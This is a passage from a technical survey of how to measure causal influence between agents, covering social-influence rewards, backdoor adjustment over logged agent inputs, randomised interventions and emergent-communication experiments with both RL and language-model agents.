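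If the model receives the policy's memory, the path through the light is closed. If it has only its own memory, that memory may still include the light, because both LSTMs process the same images, but the path is closed only to the extent that the model retains what the policy acts on. For example, if the model's memory of the light is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the agents' errors, a false reward of about 0.09 bits remains in the simpler model. Feeding the policy's LSTM state to the model would remove this doubt.

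Even with the right memory, the learned version can miss real influence. In the XOR example, the source cannot see the target's private bit, so its model predicts an even split whichever action the source takes. The reward is therefore zero, while the basic version gives 1 bit.

Influence is also hard to measure when the source is predictable. If the source almost always moves when it sees an apple, the model has few examples of it standing still beside one, so its prediction for that alternative is mostly extrapolation. A reward conditioned on the source's view and memory should also weight each action by the source's own probability of taking it, which gives the apple signal only the 0.002 bits calculated earlier. Training includes a bonus for varied actions, which helps, but the reward may still undervalue a source that steers others by following a consistent rule.

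The researchers give the learned reward only when the target is in the source's field of view, because the model's predictions are more accurate then. This does not protect against shared memories, because agents that are close together have probably seen many of the same things recently.

### Influence on another agent's next state

Many later influence rewards measure changes in the target's next state, such as its position, instead of its next action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, reward a source for reaching situations in which it affects what happens to the target. For two agents, with the source as agent 1, their measure is

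I(S₂′; S₁, A₁ | S₂, A₂)

This measure is the information that the source's state and action give about the target's next state, beyond what the target's own state and action give. It resembles transfer entropy with one step of history. Because it conditions on the target's action, a memory that both agents share cannot bias it by affecting their actions.

The measure can be wrong when the log omits part of the environment. Suppose an unlogged gate is open half the time. The source approaches only when the gate is open, and the target tries to pass through at every step. The source's movement perfectly predicts whether the target gets through, so the measure gives 1 bit of influence, although only the gate affects the outcome. Wang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the agents' states together make up the full environment state and that all of them are available during training.

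They also propose a second measure, the value of interaction, which is how much the source's state and action change the target's expected reward. It filters out interactions that have no effect on rewards. It would still credit the source for the gate, because it averages over the source's possible states and actions given only the target's state and action.

Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, condition on the source's state instead. Their measure, SCIC, is I(S′ ; A | S), where S and A are the source's state and action and S′ is the target's next state. They assume that each agent chooses its action from its current observation alone, in which case conditioning on everything the source observes closes all backdoor paths. For example, if the source observes the gate, the false influence disappears.

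If the agents have memory, SCIC has the same problem as the learned version of the social-influence reward. In the example with the light, suppose both agents act at the same time and the target's action determines its next position. The source's current view does not show the light, so SCIC gives 0.32 bits of influence.

The intervention that Du and colleagues describe takes place inside a learned model. They use stored past steps to fit a forward model, which predicts the target's next state from the source's state and action. They then replace the source's action frequencies with a uniform distribution. This changes how much weight each prediction gets without correcting the predictions.

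This matters in the example of the two unrelated agents that both cooperated less as training went on. If the target's next state records only whether it cooperated, and the source's state never changes, a forward model that fits the pooled data will reproduce the false dependence between their actions. The false influence is 0.06 bits with the logged action frequencies and 0.07 bits with uniform frequencies.

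In a game where five agents chase prey, SCIC earned more reward than a version that took its actions from the stored data. Du and colleagues conclude that the intervention makes the influence estimates more accurate. The experiment compared only rewards, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion.

### Influence on the environment and over several steps

*Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) measures how much agents change parts of the environment. The method uses an approximate model of the environment to predict the next state from the current global state and all the agents' actions. For each component of the state, such as the position of a box, it calculates the difference between the size of the predicted change and the average size when one agent's action is random, then adds up these differences over the agents.

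The method gives extra weight to components that rarely change and to those that agents have already been influencing for several steps. In a test game, two agents had to push a box to a wall together. Of the five methods tested, only the full method solved the game. This suggests that concentrating the agents' influence helps them explore, but the experiment did not test whether one agent changed another's behaviour.

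The score also ignores the direction of a change. If the source can push a box one unit left or one unit right, the change has the same size either way, so the source's score is zero. To measure influence between agents, an analyst would need to restrict the score to the target's part of the state and compare the predicted states instead of the sizes of the changes.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, do compare predicted states, and they do so over several steps. Their method works as follows:

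1. Record the full state of the game and every agent's action.
2. Replace the source's action with 64 alternatives, one at a time, and keep the other agents' actions the same.
3. Use a learned forward model to predict the next state for the real action and for each alternative.
4. Run each agent's current policy on the predicted states to continue for two more steps.
5. Average the distance between the other agents' predicted states under the real action and under the alternatives.

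MAGIC can detect an effect that appears only after a few steps, such as moving aside so that another agent can take a better route. Influence can be harmful, so MAGIC reduces the reward when the group's prospects get worse. In six StarCraft combat scenarios, it won 86.0% of games on average, compared with 78.1% for SCIC and 73.3% for the same learning algorithm without an influence reward.

Yu and colleagues also checked whether the forward model could distinguish actions with large effects from those with small ones. When predicting three steps ahead, the model averaged 0.90 over three StarCraft scenarios, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At ten steps, it averaged 0.49, and the share of games won fell from 88.8% to 68.2%. This is better evidence about measurement than game scores alone, but the model always had the full game state, so the test does not show how MAGIC handles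 missing state.

Random choices may also produce a false score. Suppose the target moves one unit left or right by coin toss, whatever the source does. If the method tosses a separate coin for each prediction, the target's predicted positions after one move will differ by one unit on average. Using more alternatives does not average this out, because distances are never negative. Yu and colleagues assume shared random draws when they derive a limit on the method's error. They write that the method samples actions from the current policies during training, but they don't specify whether the draws are shared.

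Memory also matters in step 4. The agents in the StarCraft tests have recurrent policies, but the description of how the method continues the predictions mentions only observations and available actions. If the method does not carry over each agent's memory, it predicts how agents without that history would respond.

### How the measures handle missing state

The table shows how each measure behaves when the record omits either a memory that both agents act on or a part of the environment that affects both.

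| Measure | What it holds fixed | Shared memory missing | Environment state missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, real policy | Target's observation and memory | Cannot run the policy correctly | No bias if the target's inputs are complete |
| Jaques and colleagues, learned model | Source's observation, its memory and target's current action | Can report false influence | No bias if the source's inputs are complete |
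| Wang and colleagues | Target's state and action | No bias if the environment state is complete | Can report false influence |
| Du and colleagues (SCIC) | Source's state | Can report false influence | No bias if the source's inputs are complete |
| Park and colleagues | Global state and other agents' actions | No bias if the environment state is complete | Can report false influence |
| Yu and colleagues (MAGIC) | Global state and other agents' actions | No bias at the first step, but later steps can be wrong | Can report false influence |

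The entries for learned models also assume that the model is accurate and was trained on enough different source actions. Every measure is vulnerable to some kind of missing state. SCIC and the learned version of the social-influence reward need a record of everything the source acted on, while the others need a record of everything else that could have affected the outcome they measure.

In a game, the simulator can supply either the source agent's inputs or the full state of the environment. For agents that work on a shared code repository or the open web, the inputs are probably easier to store. This favours measures that condition on the source agent's inputs, provided they include its memory.

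## Which records are enough to remove confounding

If a log contains everything the source's policy used to choose an action, an analyst can estimate that action's effect on the target without bias from common causes. The log doesn't need to include the target's memory or most of the environment.

### The source-input condition

Let X be everything the source's policy reads when it acts, including its memory. The log is enough to remove confounding if it contains all of X and the random draw behind the source's choice affects nothing except that choice.

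1. A backdoor path starts with an arrow into the source's action. That arrow must come from a direct cause of the action, so it comes from an input or from the random draw.
2. The random draw has no other connections, so no path continues through it. Every backdoor path therefore runs through an input.
3. That input is not a collider on the path, because one of its arrows points out towards the action. Holding the input fixed closes the path, whatever lies further along it.
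4. The inputs exist before the action, so the action cannot have changed them. Holding them fixed removes none of the action's effect and opens no path through a later collider.

*Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) states the standard result in causal inference that an effect is identifiable if the direct causes of the supposed cause can be measured.

The formula follows from the same reasoning. Let u stand for everything outside the source's inputs, such as the target's memory. An intervention leaves the frequencies of x and u unchanged, so

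P(b | do(a)) = Σ P(x) P(u | x) P(b | a, x, u)

The source chooses its action from x alone. Among steps with the same x, u is therefore equally common whichever action the source took, and we can replace P(u | x) with P(u | a, x). Summing over u then gives the backdoor adjustment formula:

P(b | do(a)) = Σ P(x) P(b | a, x)

The analyst finds how often the target did b after action a in each recorded situation, then averages these rates, weighting each situation by how common it is overall. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) proves the same formula for causal graphs of any size. The formula does not contain the unrecorded u, and *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* (2026) notes that unobservable variables are not a problem as long as they do not appear in the expression for the effect.

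Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, also write the formula as a division:

P(b | do(a)) = Σ P(x, a, b) / P(a | x)

This version leads to inverse-probability weighting. The analyst takes every step on which the source did a and the target did b, counts it 1/P(a | x) times, and divides the total by the number of steps in the log. A step on which the source's action was unlikely in its situation gets a large weight, because it represents many similar steps on which the source did something else. The method requires the source's action probabilities but no model of the target.

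Both versions give an average effect, so they still miss the influence in the XOR example. Bareinboim and colleagues put questions about the effects of interventions in one layer, and questions about what would have happened in a particular case in another.

### The hidden-bit example with the bit in the log

In the hidden-bit example, both agents copy Z with probability 0.9, and the raw log shows a false difference of 0.64. Z is the source's only input, so logging it is enough to remove the confounding. The adjustment formula then gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for either source action, so the estimated influence is zero.

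Weighting gives the same answer. Both agents play 1 on 410 of 1,000 typical steps, 405 when Z is 1 and 5 when Z is 0. The weighted count is 405/0.9 + 5/0.1 = 500, or half of all steps. The source plays 0 and the target plays 1 on 90 steps, split evenly between the two values of Z, so their weighted count is also 45/0.1 + 45/0.9 = 500.

Adjustment also recovers influence that does not show up in the raw log. In the version where the target avoids the source's action, adjusting for Z gives the correct probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70.

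The log needs to include what the source observed about the common cause, even if that observation was wrong. Suppose the source does not see Z but reads a sensor for it that is right 90% of the time, and copies that reading with probability 0.9. The raw difference is now 0.51. Adjusting for the source's sensor reading removes all of it, even though the log never contains Z. Adjusting for an equally accurate sensor that the source did not read leaves a false difference of 0.25.

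### Applying the condition to a language-model agent

The probability of each token that a language model produces depends on the model's weights, its context and its sampling settings, such as temperature. To meet the source-input condition, a log therefore needs three things for each turn:

- the full context as the model received it, including the system prompt, tool definitions and retrieved documents
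- the exact model version
- the sampling settings and any rules that restrict the output

The model version matters because agents can drift during training. If two unrelated agents both cooperate less as training goes on, their actions will appear dependent. The source's weights at each step are one of its inputs, so comparing only steps with the same weights removes this false dependence.

Some research traces come close to meeting the condition. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists what each agent saw and summarizes what it produced. In one arithmetic problem, a "Programming Expert" saw the query and the output of a "Mathematical Analyst". An "Inspector" saw both of these and the Programming Expert's program. To estimate how the program affected the Inspector, an analyst would adjust for the query and the Mathematical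 Analyst's output, which are common causes of what the two agents did and the Programming Expert's only listed inputs. With many such traces, plus the model versions and settings, the estimate would be free of confounding.

Estimation is harder because long contexts almost never repeat exactly, so an analyst cannot count what happened after each action in each context. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) recommends double machine learning. This method uses flexible models to predict the action and the outcome from the context, then estimates the effect from what those predictions leave unexplained. Weighting does not require a model of the outcome, but the probability of any exact message is tiny. The analyst would therefore have to group messages, for example into those that recommend approval and those that do not, and estimate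 each group's probability by sampling the source model repeatedly on the logged context.

Frauen and colleagues also discuss routers, programs that assign each query to one of several language models. If a router sends harder queries to a larger model, the larger model can look worse than it is. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for backdoor adjustment. Under the source-input condition, they are enough if the router reads only those two things. The question remains open when the router, or a person choosing a model, also uses information that the log lacks.

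### What breaks the condition

*Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) points out that the effect might not be identifiable if some direct causes of the action are missing from the records. Modern agent software leaves several such causes unrecorded.

Compaction can make the log differ from what the model read. OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next run and is not meant for people to interpret. Agent Client Protocol, a specification for how agents communicate with client programs, tells agents to omit the summary if they have no unencrypted version that a user may see. Evaluations can have the same gap. *Compaction*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes an option that leaves the compression to the model's provider. By contrast, Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a procedure that returns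 the summary in a block the developer can store.

An analyst may still be able to use an encrypted summary for weighting, because weighting requires the source agent's action probabilities but doesn't require reading its inputs. If the provider still accepts the stored summary, the analyst can resubmit it and estimate those probabilities by sampling the model's next action many times.

Deleting text is a smaller problem than summarising it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a service that clears old tool results before the prompt reaches the model, so a developer's copy of the conversation may include text that the model did not read. Adjusting for this extra text does no harm, because it also predates the action and the copy still contains everything the model read.

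Shared seeds violate the condition even when the log holds every input. If two agents run the same model on the same prompt with the same seed, they give the same answer every time, and the source appears to control the target completely. Logging the seed closes the backdoor path, but the seed and the inputs together determine the source's action, so the log contains no steps where the source acted differently in the same situation. No analysis can fix this afterwards, but giving each agent a separate seed prevents it.

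Agents often do several things in one turn. Suppose the source decides by coin toss whether to approve a change, posts its decision as a message and sets a flag in the repository to match. The target ignores the message and follows the flag with probability 0.9. If the log omits the flag, the message appears to have an effect of 0.8, although its true effect is zero. Logging the flag would not help, because the flag and the message always agree. The analyst can only estimate the effect of the whole turn, and should define the action as the whole turn.

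One response to missing inputs is to infer them. Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, want to know how an agent's state affects its own action when a hidden factor influences its actions over time. They adjust for the previous state and action, which a neural network guesses from the current state. The adjustment formula requires them to average over how often each past occurs overall. Their algorithm instead draws a past that fits the current state s, which gives

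Σ P(past | s) P(a | s, past) = P(a | s)

If both learned distributions are accurate, the result is the unadjusted probability that Vo and colleagues started with. They report better scores than standard methods when they add artificial confounding, but the improvement probably comes from something other than backdoor adjustment. Without further assumptions, adjusting for a guess based on the log cannot block a backdoor path that the logged variables don't block.

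### Positivity and predictable agents

Both estimators require positivity, meaning the source could have taken each compared action in each recorded situation. If the source in the hidden-bit example always copied Z, the log would contain no step with Z = 0 and A = 1. A target that copies Z and a target that copies the source would then produce identical logs, even with Z recorded. A language model whose software always picks the most likely token causes the same problem, because it gives only one output for each input.

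A nearly deterministic source satisfies positivity in principle but makes the estimate very noisy. The table shows how many steps the weighted estimate of influence needs to reach a standard error of 0.05 in the hidden-bit example when Z is logged and the source's probabilities are known.

| Probability that the source copies Z | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 |
| 0.9 | 2,200 |
| 0.99 | 20,200 |
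| 0.999 | 200,200 |

Frauen and colleagues identify weak overlap as an open problem for text, because many candidate messages appear only in a narrow range of contexts. The problem is worse with a capable agent, because it has usually settled on one good action.

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, calculate how many trials it takes to find the links between an agent's modules, such as its payment and shipping services. Running ln(n/δ)/(qr) trials per link is enough to keep the probability of missing any of n real links to at most δ, where q is the smallest probability that the relevant action occurs and r is the smallest probability of detecting its effect. With ten links, δ = 0.05 and r = 0.9, that is 12 trials per link if the action occurs half the time and about 590 if it occurs 1% of the time.

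This guarantee covers only missed links. Song and Cai treat an executed action as "intervention-like evidence" and check whether the same response follows it repeatedly, with a consistent direction and delay. In the hidden-bit example, the target's action matches the source's previous action 82% of the time, always one step later, so the false link would probably pass this check. Repetition does not help because, according to their own theory, when a hidden factor drives both an action and a later state, even the best predictor fitted to observed data has an error under intervention that more observations cannot remove.

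### When unlogged reasoning is harmless

Leaving a model's written reasoning out of the log causes no bias if the software deletes the reasoning after the turn and nothing else reads it. The reasoning then depends only on the logged context and random draws, and it affects only the action. It is effectively part of the source's random draw, and controlling for the logged context blocks the path from the action back through the reasoning. Leaving out a private summary of a fully logged conversation causes no bias for the same reason.

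Missing reasoning affects the choice of weights. Suppose the source is equally likely to approve or reject given its context, but by the end of its reasoning it is 99% committed to one option. A provider that returns token probabilities will report the 99%. Weighting by those probabilities is valid, but in an example like the table's, it needs about 20,200 steps instead of 800. Sampling the source repeatedly from the start of its turn, with fresh reasoning each time, would recover the 50% and bring the requirement back down to 800 steps.

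Reasoning can become a confounder if it persists. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an on-demand option that can keep recent turns together with their thinking. Suppose that on turn 3 the source privately decides whether to distrust a data source, with each choice equally likely. On turn 5 it records the decision in a configuration file. On turn 20 it posts a message that matches the decision with probability 0.9. The target ignores the message and, with probability 0.9, follows the file. These are the same probabilities as in the hidden-bit example, so the message appears to have an effect of 0.64 when it has none. The source influenced the target through the file it wrote fifteen turns earlier.

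Holding the file edit fixed removes the error, because the private decision reached the target only through that edit. An analyst should therefore adjust for the source's earlier actions, even those that have dropped out of its context. Persistent reasoning causes no bias if everything else it affected is either irrelevant to the target or held fixed.

The reasoning may also reach the target directly, for example when a coordinating program forwards it. The reasoning is then a common cause of the source's action and the target's response, so a record of the source's context is not enough. Also logging the reasoning removes this confounding but leads to the near-determinism just described.

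### How extra conditioning can create bias

Peters and Bühlmann give an exact rule for when a set of variables is valid for adjustment. The set must contain no variable that lies on a causal path from the action to the outcome, and nothing that such a variable affects. It must also block every other path between the action and the outcome. If a set breaks this rule, the adjustment formula gives a wrong answer for some system with the same causal graph.

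State recorded after the action often breaks the rule. It may be a mediator, like the shared file in the earlier example, or a collider. Suppose the source decides by coin toss whether to commit code, and half the time the repository already has a defect that the log omits. The build fails if there is a commit, a defect or both. The target sees the defect directly and opens a repair ticket with probability 0.9 if there is a defect and 0.1 otherwise. The commit has no effect on the target. Among failed builds, though, the target opens a ticket in 50% of cases with a commit and 90% of cases without one, because a build that failed without a commit must have had a defect. Analysts can adjust for state recorded after the action by accident if their software saves the repository's state at the end of each turn instead of the start.

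Adjusting for variables recorded before the action can cause bias too. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) uses causal graphs to explain which variables an analyst should leave out. It describes one case, called M-bias, and notes that matching methods typically include every observed pre-treatment variable.

Suppose the source and the target each have a private sensor that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each agent copies its sensor with probability 0.9, and a dashboard shows an alert if either sensor reads 1. The agents do not affect each other, and their actions are independent in the raw log. If the log contains the dashboard but neither sensor, adjusting for the alert produces a false influence of −0.23, because when there is an alert and the source played 0, the target's sensor probably caused the alert.

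Adjusting for a complete record of the source's inputs prevents M-bias. It blocks every backdoor path at an input, so adding the dashboard, or anything else from before the action, cannot reopen one. Adding variables that help predict the target may make the estimate more precise. The working rule is to adjust for all of the source's inputs, add other variables from before the action if they are useful, and leave out everything recorded later.

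### Effects of a sequence of actions

An analyst may want to measure the combined effect of several actions, such as a series of messages. The target's reply to the first message then affects the source's second message. Leaving that reply out of the analysis causes confounding, but holding it fixed can distort the estimated effect of the first message.

The solution is to adjust step by step. Sequential ignorability is the assumption that, at each step, the source's choice is independent of how the target would respond to any given sequence of actions, once we know the recorded history up to that step. A log of the source's inputs at every step satisfies it, under the same requirement of independent random draws. For two actions, with inputs x₁ and x₂, the effect is

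P(b | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ P(x₁) P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) P(b | x₁, a₁, x₂, a₂)

This is the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins developed. It lets the second input vary as it naturally would after the first action, instead of holding it fixed. The weighted version divides by the product of the source's probabilities at each step.

Suppose the source tosses a coin to decide whether to offer the target extra computing time. Half the time, the target already has spare capacity, which the log does not record. The target says yes if it has spare capacity or gets the offer. The source then sends a task with probability 0.9 after a yes and 0.1 after a no. Later, the target finishes an unrelated report on time with probability 0.9 if it had spare capacity at the start and 0.1 if it did not. Neither the offer nor the task affects the report.

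| Method | Report on time after offer and task | Report on time after neither | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reply | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Compare only runs with a yes | 0.50 | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| g-formula | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The reply is always yes after an offer, so it gives no information about capacity, but without an offer, capacity can be inferred exactly from the reply. The g-formula averages over the two replies, weighting each by how often it occurs without an offer, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

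The number of runs that follow a particular sequence of choices falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. If the source makes ten choices by coin toss, only one run in 1,024 will follow any given sequence, on average.

Recording every input is sufficient to remove confounding, but not always necessary. *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013; first presented in 1995) gives an example in which physicians twice prescribe a drug that prevents a type of pneumonia. The first dose depends on the patient's history, which is missing from the data. The second depends on the first dose and on later episodes of pneumonia, which are in the data. The combined effect of the two doses is still identifiable, because the missing history affects survival only through the doses. Pearl and Robins also show that a poor choice of variables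 to adjust for at an early step can rule out any valid choice later. Choosing a set with no unnecessary variables at each step avoids this.

### How far back the log must go

When some of the source's inputs are missing, an analyst can use the Causal ID algorithm to check whether an effect is still identifiable, meaning that it can be computed from the recorded variables. The algorithm takes a causal graph in which double-headed arrows mark hidden common causes. It was designed for finite graphs, but a long run adds new variables at every step, and a chain of hidden common causes from the distant past could make a recent effect unidentifiable.

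Jahn and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs to look back only a limited number of steps before the action. They assume that the pattern of arrows is the same at every step, though the strength and form of the effects may change. If there are w recorded variables per step and no direct effect or hidden common cause spans more than L steps, it is enough to go back

C = L × 2^(Lw) × (Lw + 1)^(2Lw + 2)

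steps. With L = 1, this is 2,916 steps for two variables, 524,288 for three and about 156 million for four. It is a worst-case limit, and Jahn and colleagues suspect that the true requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

The analysis must include some steps before the action. In one of their examples, the action is at step 1 and the outcome at step 2, but hidden common causes involving a variable at step 0 make the effect unidentifiable. An analyst who started the graph at step 1 would wrongly conclude that the effect could be computed.

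The same limit applies to delayed effects. If the effect is identifiable at every delay shorter than C steps, it is identifiable at all longer delays. Checking only a few short delays is not enough. Jahn and colleagues construct graphs with w variables in which the action's effect on every variable is identifiable at delays of up to w/3 − 1 steps, but its effect on one variable at a much longer delay is not.

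The algorithm is hard to apply to agent logs mainly because it requires a causal graph showing which variables affect which others and where hidden common causes may exist. That graph changes whenever an agent starts a new helper or finds a new shared folder. The result also establishes only whether an effect is identifiable. It does not provide an efficient way to calculate the effect, and in some graphs an accurate estimate requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the size of the graph. If the log contains all of the source's inputs, the analyst needs neither the full graph nor the search through the past, because those inputs already contain everything relevant from earlier steps.

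## Randomising an agent's actions or messages

An analyst who cannot record everything the source agent read can instead set its action by coin toss. The toss is independent of the hidden state, so steps assigned one action differ from steps assigned the other only by chance and in the action itself. The analyst then needs to log only the result of each toss and what the target agent did next.

### Why a coin toss removes confounding

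When a coin flip sets the source's action, the flip is the action's only cause and affects nothing else. This leaves no backdoor path, whether the hidden state is a document, a memory or the stage of training. Among the steps where the flip set the action to a, the share on which the target did b is therefore an unbiased estimate of P(b | do(a)).

In the hidden-bit example, the ordinary log shows a false difference of 0.64 because both agents copy Z. Suppose the analyst replaces the source's action with a coin toss on each of 400 steps. Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever action the coin toss gives, so the target plays 1 on about half the steps in each group. The estimated influence is close to zero, with a standard error of 0.05, and the analyst does not need to know Z to obtain it.

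Randomisation also separates logged variables that always occur together. In the earlier example, the message always matched the flag in the log, but the target followed only the flag. If an experimenter randomises the message and leaves the flag alone, the target will do the same thing after either message.

The toss has to be independent of everything else, including the target's own random draws, so the experimenter's code and the target must not share a random seed. The experimenter also has to keep every step in the comparison. If some forced actions crash the run and she drops the crashed runs, she selects on a collider, and the two groups are no longer alike.

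### What an experiment costs

Forcing an agent to act at random disrupts its task. A source agent that has information about which of two branches to merge will pick the right one far more often than a coin toss will. An experimenter can limit the damage by randomising only a few steps, but the experiment then takes longer. If one step in 20 is randomised, collecting 400 forced steps requires a run of 8,000 steps.

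Frequent randomisation can also change how the target responds. Suppose the source's recommendations are right 95% of the time and the target has learned to follow them. If coin flips replace all the recommendations, they are right half the time, and a target that notices will stop following them. If coin flips replace one in 20, the recommendations are still right about 93% of the time. The second experiment comes closer to measuring the source's influence in normal operation.

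The result also depends on the situations in which the experimenter forces an action. A source that normally sends a warning once in a hundred steps will send one on about half of all steps if a fair coin decides. If the target reacts strongly to a first warning but barely to repeated ones, the experiment will mostly measure the effect of repeated warnings. An estimate from one pair of agents may not hold after a developer changes either agent's model, prompt or tools.

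An intervention can force the source to take an action it would never choose. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn against testing whether agents communicate by cutting the channel after training. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a target may fail when its message input becomes all zeros, even if the messages were never useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend training the agents from scratch with and without the channel. That comparison avoids the unfamiliar input but measures how the channel affects what the agents learn, not how a trained target responds to a message.

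### Messages that predicted actions without affecting the listener

The main experiment by Lowe and colleagues is an early demonstration that an agent can ignore messages that look informative. Their agents were small neural networks that learned to play matrix games by trial and error. In a matrix game, two agents choose actions simultaneously, and a table gives each agent's payoff for every pair of actions. Before acting, each agent sent the other one symbol, with no penalty to its payoff. Each agent had two, four or eight actions and four, six or ten symbols to choose from.

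When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. The researchers then drew new payoffs each round from a normal distribution and showed both agents both payoff tables. With these changes, each agent's symbol helped predict that agent's next action. The mutual information between symbol and action, called speaker consistency, was about 0.2 nats in the smallest games, compared with 0.001 when the symbols were random.

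Lowe and colleagues then scrambled the channel by replacing every symbol sent during training with one drawn at random, so neither agent's choice of symbol could affect the other. The table gives speaker consistency in nats for this version and three others.

| Version | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal channel | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled channel | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
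| No training for the message policy | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for actions and messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no detectable difference, so the pattern in the symbols did not arise because they were useful. It arose because each agent used one network to choose both its action and its symbol. To choose actions, the network had to sort games by the best action. The part that produced symbols used the same sorted information, so even an untrained message policy sent different symbols before different actions. When separate networks chose the actions and the symbols, most of the pattern disappeared.

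The agents had little reason to use each other's symbols, because the payoff tables already contained most of the information the symbols could convey. Lowe and colleagues trained a classifier to predict an agent's action, and removing that agent's symbol from the inputs did not significantly reduce the classifier's accuracy.

The payoff tables are a common cause of each agent's symbol and the other agent's action. If a log omitted the tables, one agent's symbols could predict the other's actions even though the agents had almost no influence on each other. The researchers call a dependence between an agent's messages and its own observations or actions "positive signalling", and an effect of messages on the agent that receives them "positive listening". They found that most measures in use at the time could detect only positive signalling.

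### The causal influence of communication

To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC). Jaques and colleagues developed a similar measure at the same time. CIC is in effect the average of the basic social-influence reward, with symbols in place of actions. In each new game, the researchers enter every possible symbol into the target's policy while keeping the target's observation the same, and weight the symbols by the source's probabilities of sending them. This gives the mutual information between symbol and action within that game, and they then average it over many games. The payoffs stay fixed while the symbol changes, so they cannot confound the result.

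A target that ignores every symbol has a CIC of zero by this definition, but Lowe and colleagues report minimums of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three game sizes. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of symbols, so their calculation seems to have added a constant. A target with two actions also cannot have a mutual information above 0.69 nats. The useful figure is the excess over the minimum, which averaged 0.022, 0.005 and 0.000 nats. CIC was within 2% of the minimum in 89%, 98% and 99.9% of games.

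Because of the weights, CIC would also be near zero if the source always sent the same symbol in a given game. That was not the reason here, because the source's choice of symbol varied a great deal within each of the smallest games, with an average entropy of 1.12 nats out of a possible 1.39.

CIC requires a copy of the target's policy and all of its inputs. This requirement was easy to meet in these games because the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Lowe and colleagues caution that the calculation must hold fixed everything else that affects the target's action. Randomising symbols during live play would avoid this requirement but would take many more rounds.

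### A response that averages to zero

A measure based on how often messages and actions occur together can also miss listening completely. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, calculated from counts over many games. Lowe and colleagues describe a case in which it fails. The game has two actions and new payoffs in every round, and the source always truthfully announces what it will do. The target picks its best response, which depends on both the announcement and the payoffs.

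The target's best response to an announcement of action 1 is action 1 under some payoffs and action 2 under others. Across many games, the target plays each action half the time after either announcement, so instantaneous coordination is zero.

The target's best responses to the two announcements depend on separate, independent payoffs, so they differ in half of all games. In those games, changing the announcement always changes the target's action, so the mutual information is 1 bit if both announcements are equally likely. In the other half, it is zero. Computing the mutual information within each game and then averaging gives 0.5 bits, all of which the measure misses when the games are pooled.

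Randomising the announcements would leave the pooled result at zero, as with the private bit in the XOR example. An experimenter has to compare announcements at the same payoffs, which requires recording the payoffs or testing both announcements in the same game.

### Choosing the replacement message

The effect of a message depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested pairs of language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. They intervened on the message just before it reached the receiving model and kept everything else about that model the same. The receiving model got either no message, a message about a different problem from the same test, or a message it had generated for itself.

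On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the message lowered the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model by 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. This small difference was the sum of two larger, opposing effects. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and replacing it with the message about the right problem raised accuracy by 5.17 points. An experiment that only switched the channel on and off would have shown almost no effect, although both the presence of a message and its content affected accuracy.

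With an 8-billion-parameter model, both estimates changed sign, to +3.96 and −2.29 points. Those figures come from only 60 problems, so they are weak evidence of a real reversal. On MATH-500, a harder problem set, the smaller model gained 15.00 points from the channel, but it still gained 8.33 points when the message was about a different problem.

The self-generated message tests whether a second agent is needed. On GSM8K, the smaller model scored 2.00 points higher with its own message than with the other agent's, a difference that could be due to chance. The message content helped, but there is no evidence that it had to come from another agent.

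Other recent experiments with language-model agents use several replacements. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compares a real message with a hidden one and a placebo in the same format, in synthetic tasks where the target takes a single action. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) holds a game's history fixed and compares seven conditions, including the partner's real message, unrelated text with and without the partner's formatting, and no message. A placebo is useful because a target may respond to the arrival of a message whatever its content.

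The choice of comparison also matters when the effect is large. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent to find treasure in a set of tunnels and another to collect it. In a typical run, one of the finder's five symbols meant that the treasure was in the last tunnel about 75% of the time. When they overrode the channel with that symbol, the collector reached the tunnel in an average of 36 steps, compared with 101 when the finder sent its usual messages. This is strong evidence that the collector responded to the channel, but it compares a constant symbol with a changing series. Forcing a different constant symbol would have tested more directly whether the collector responded to the symbol's meaning.

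### Messages that may go unread

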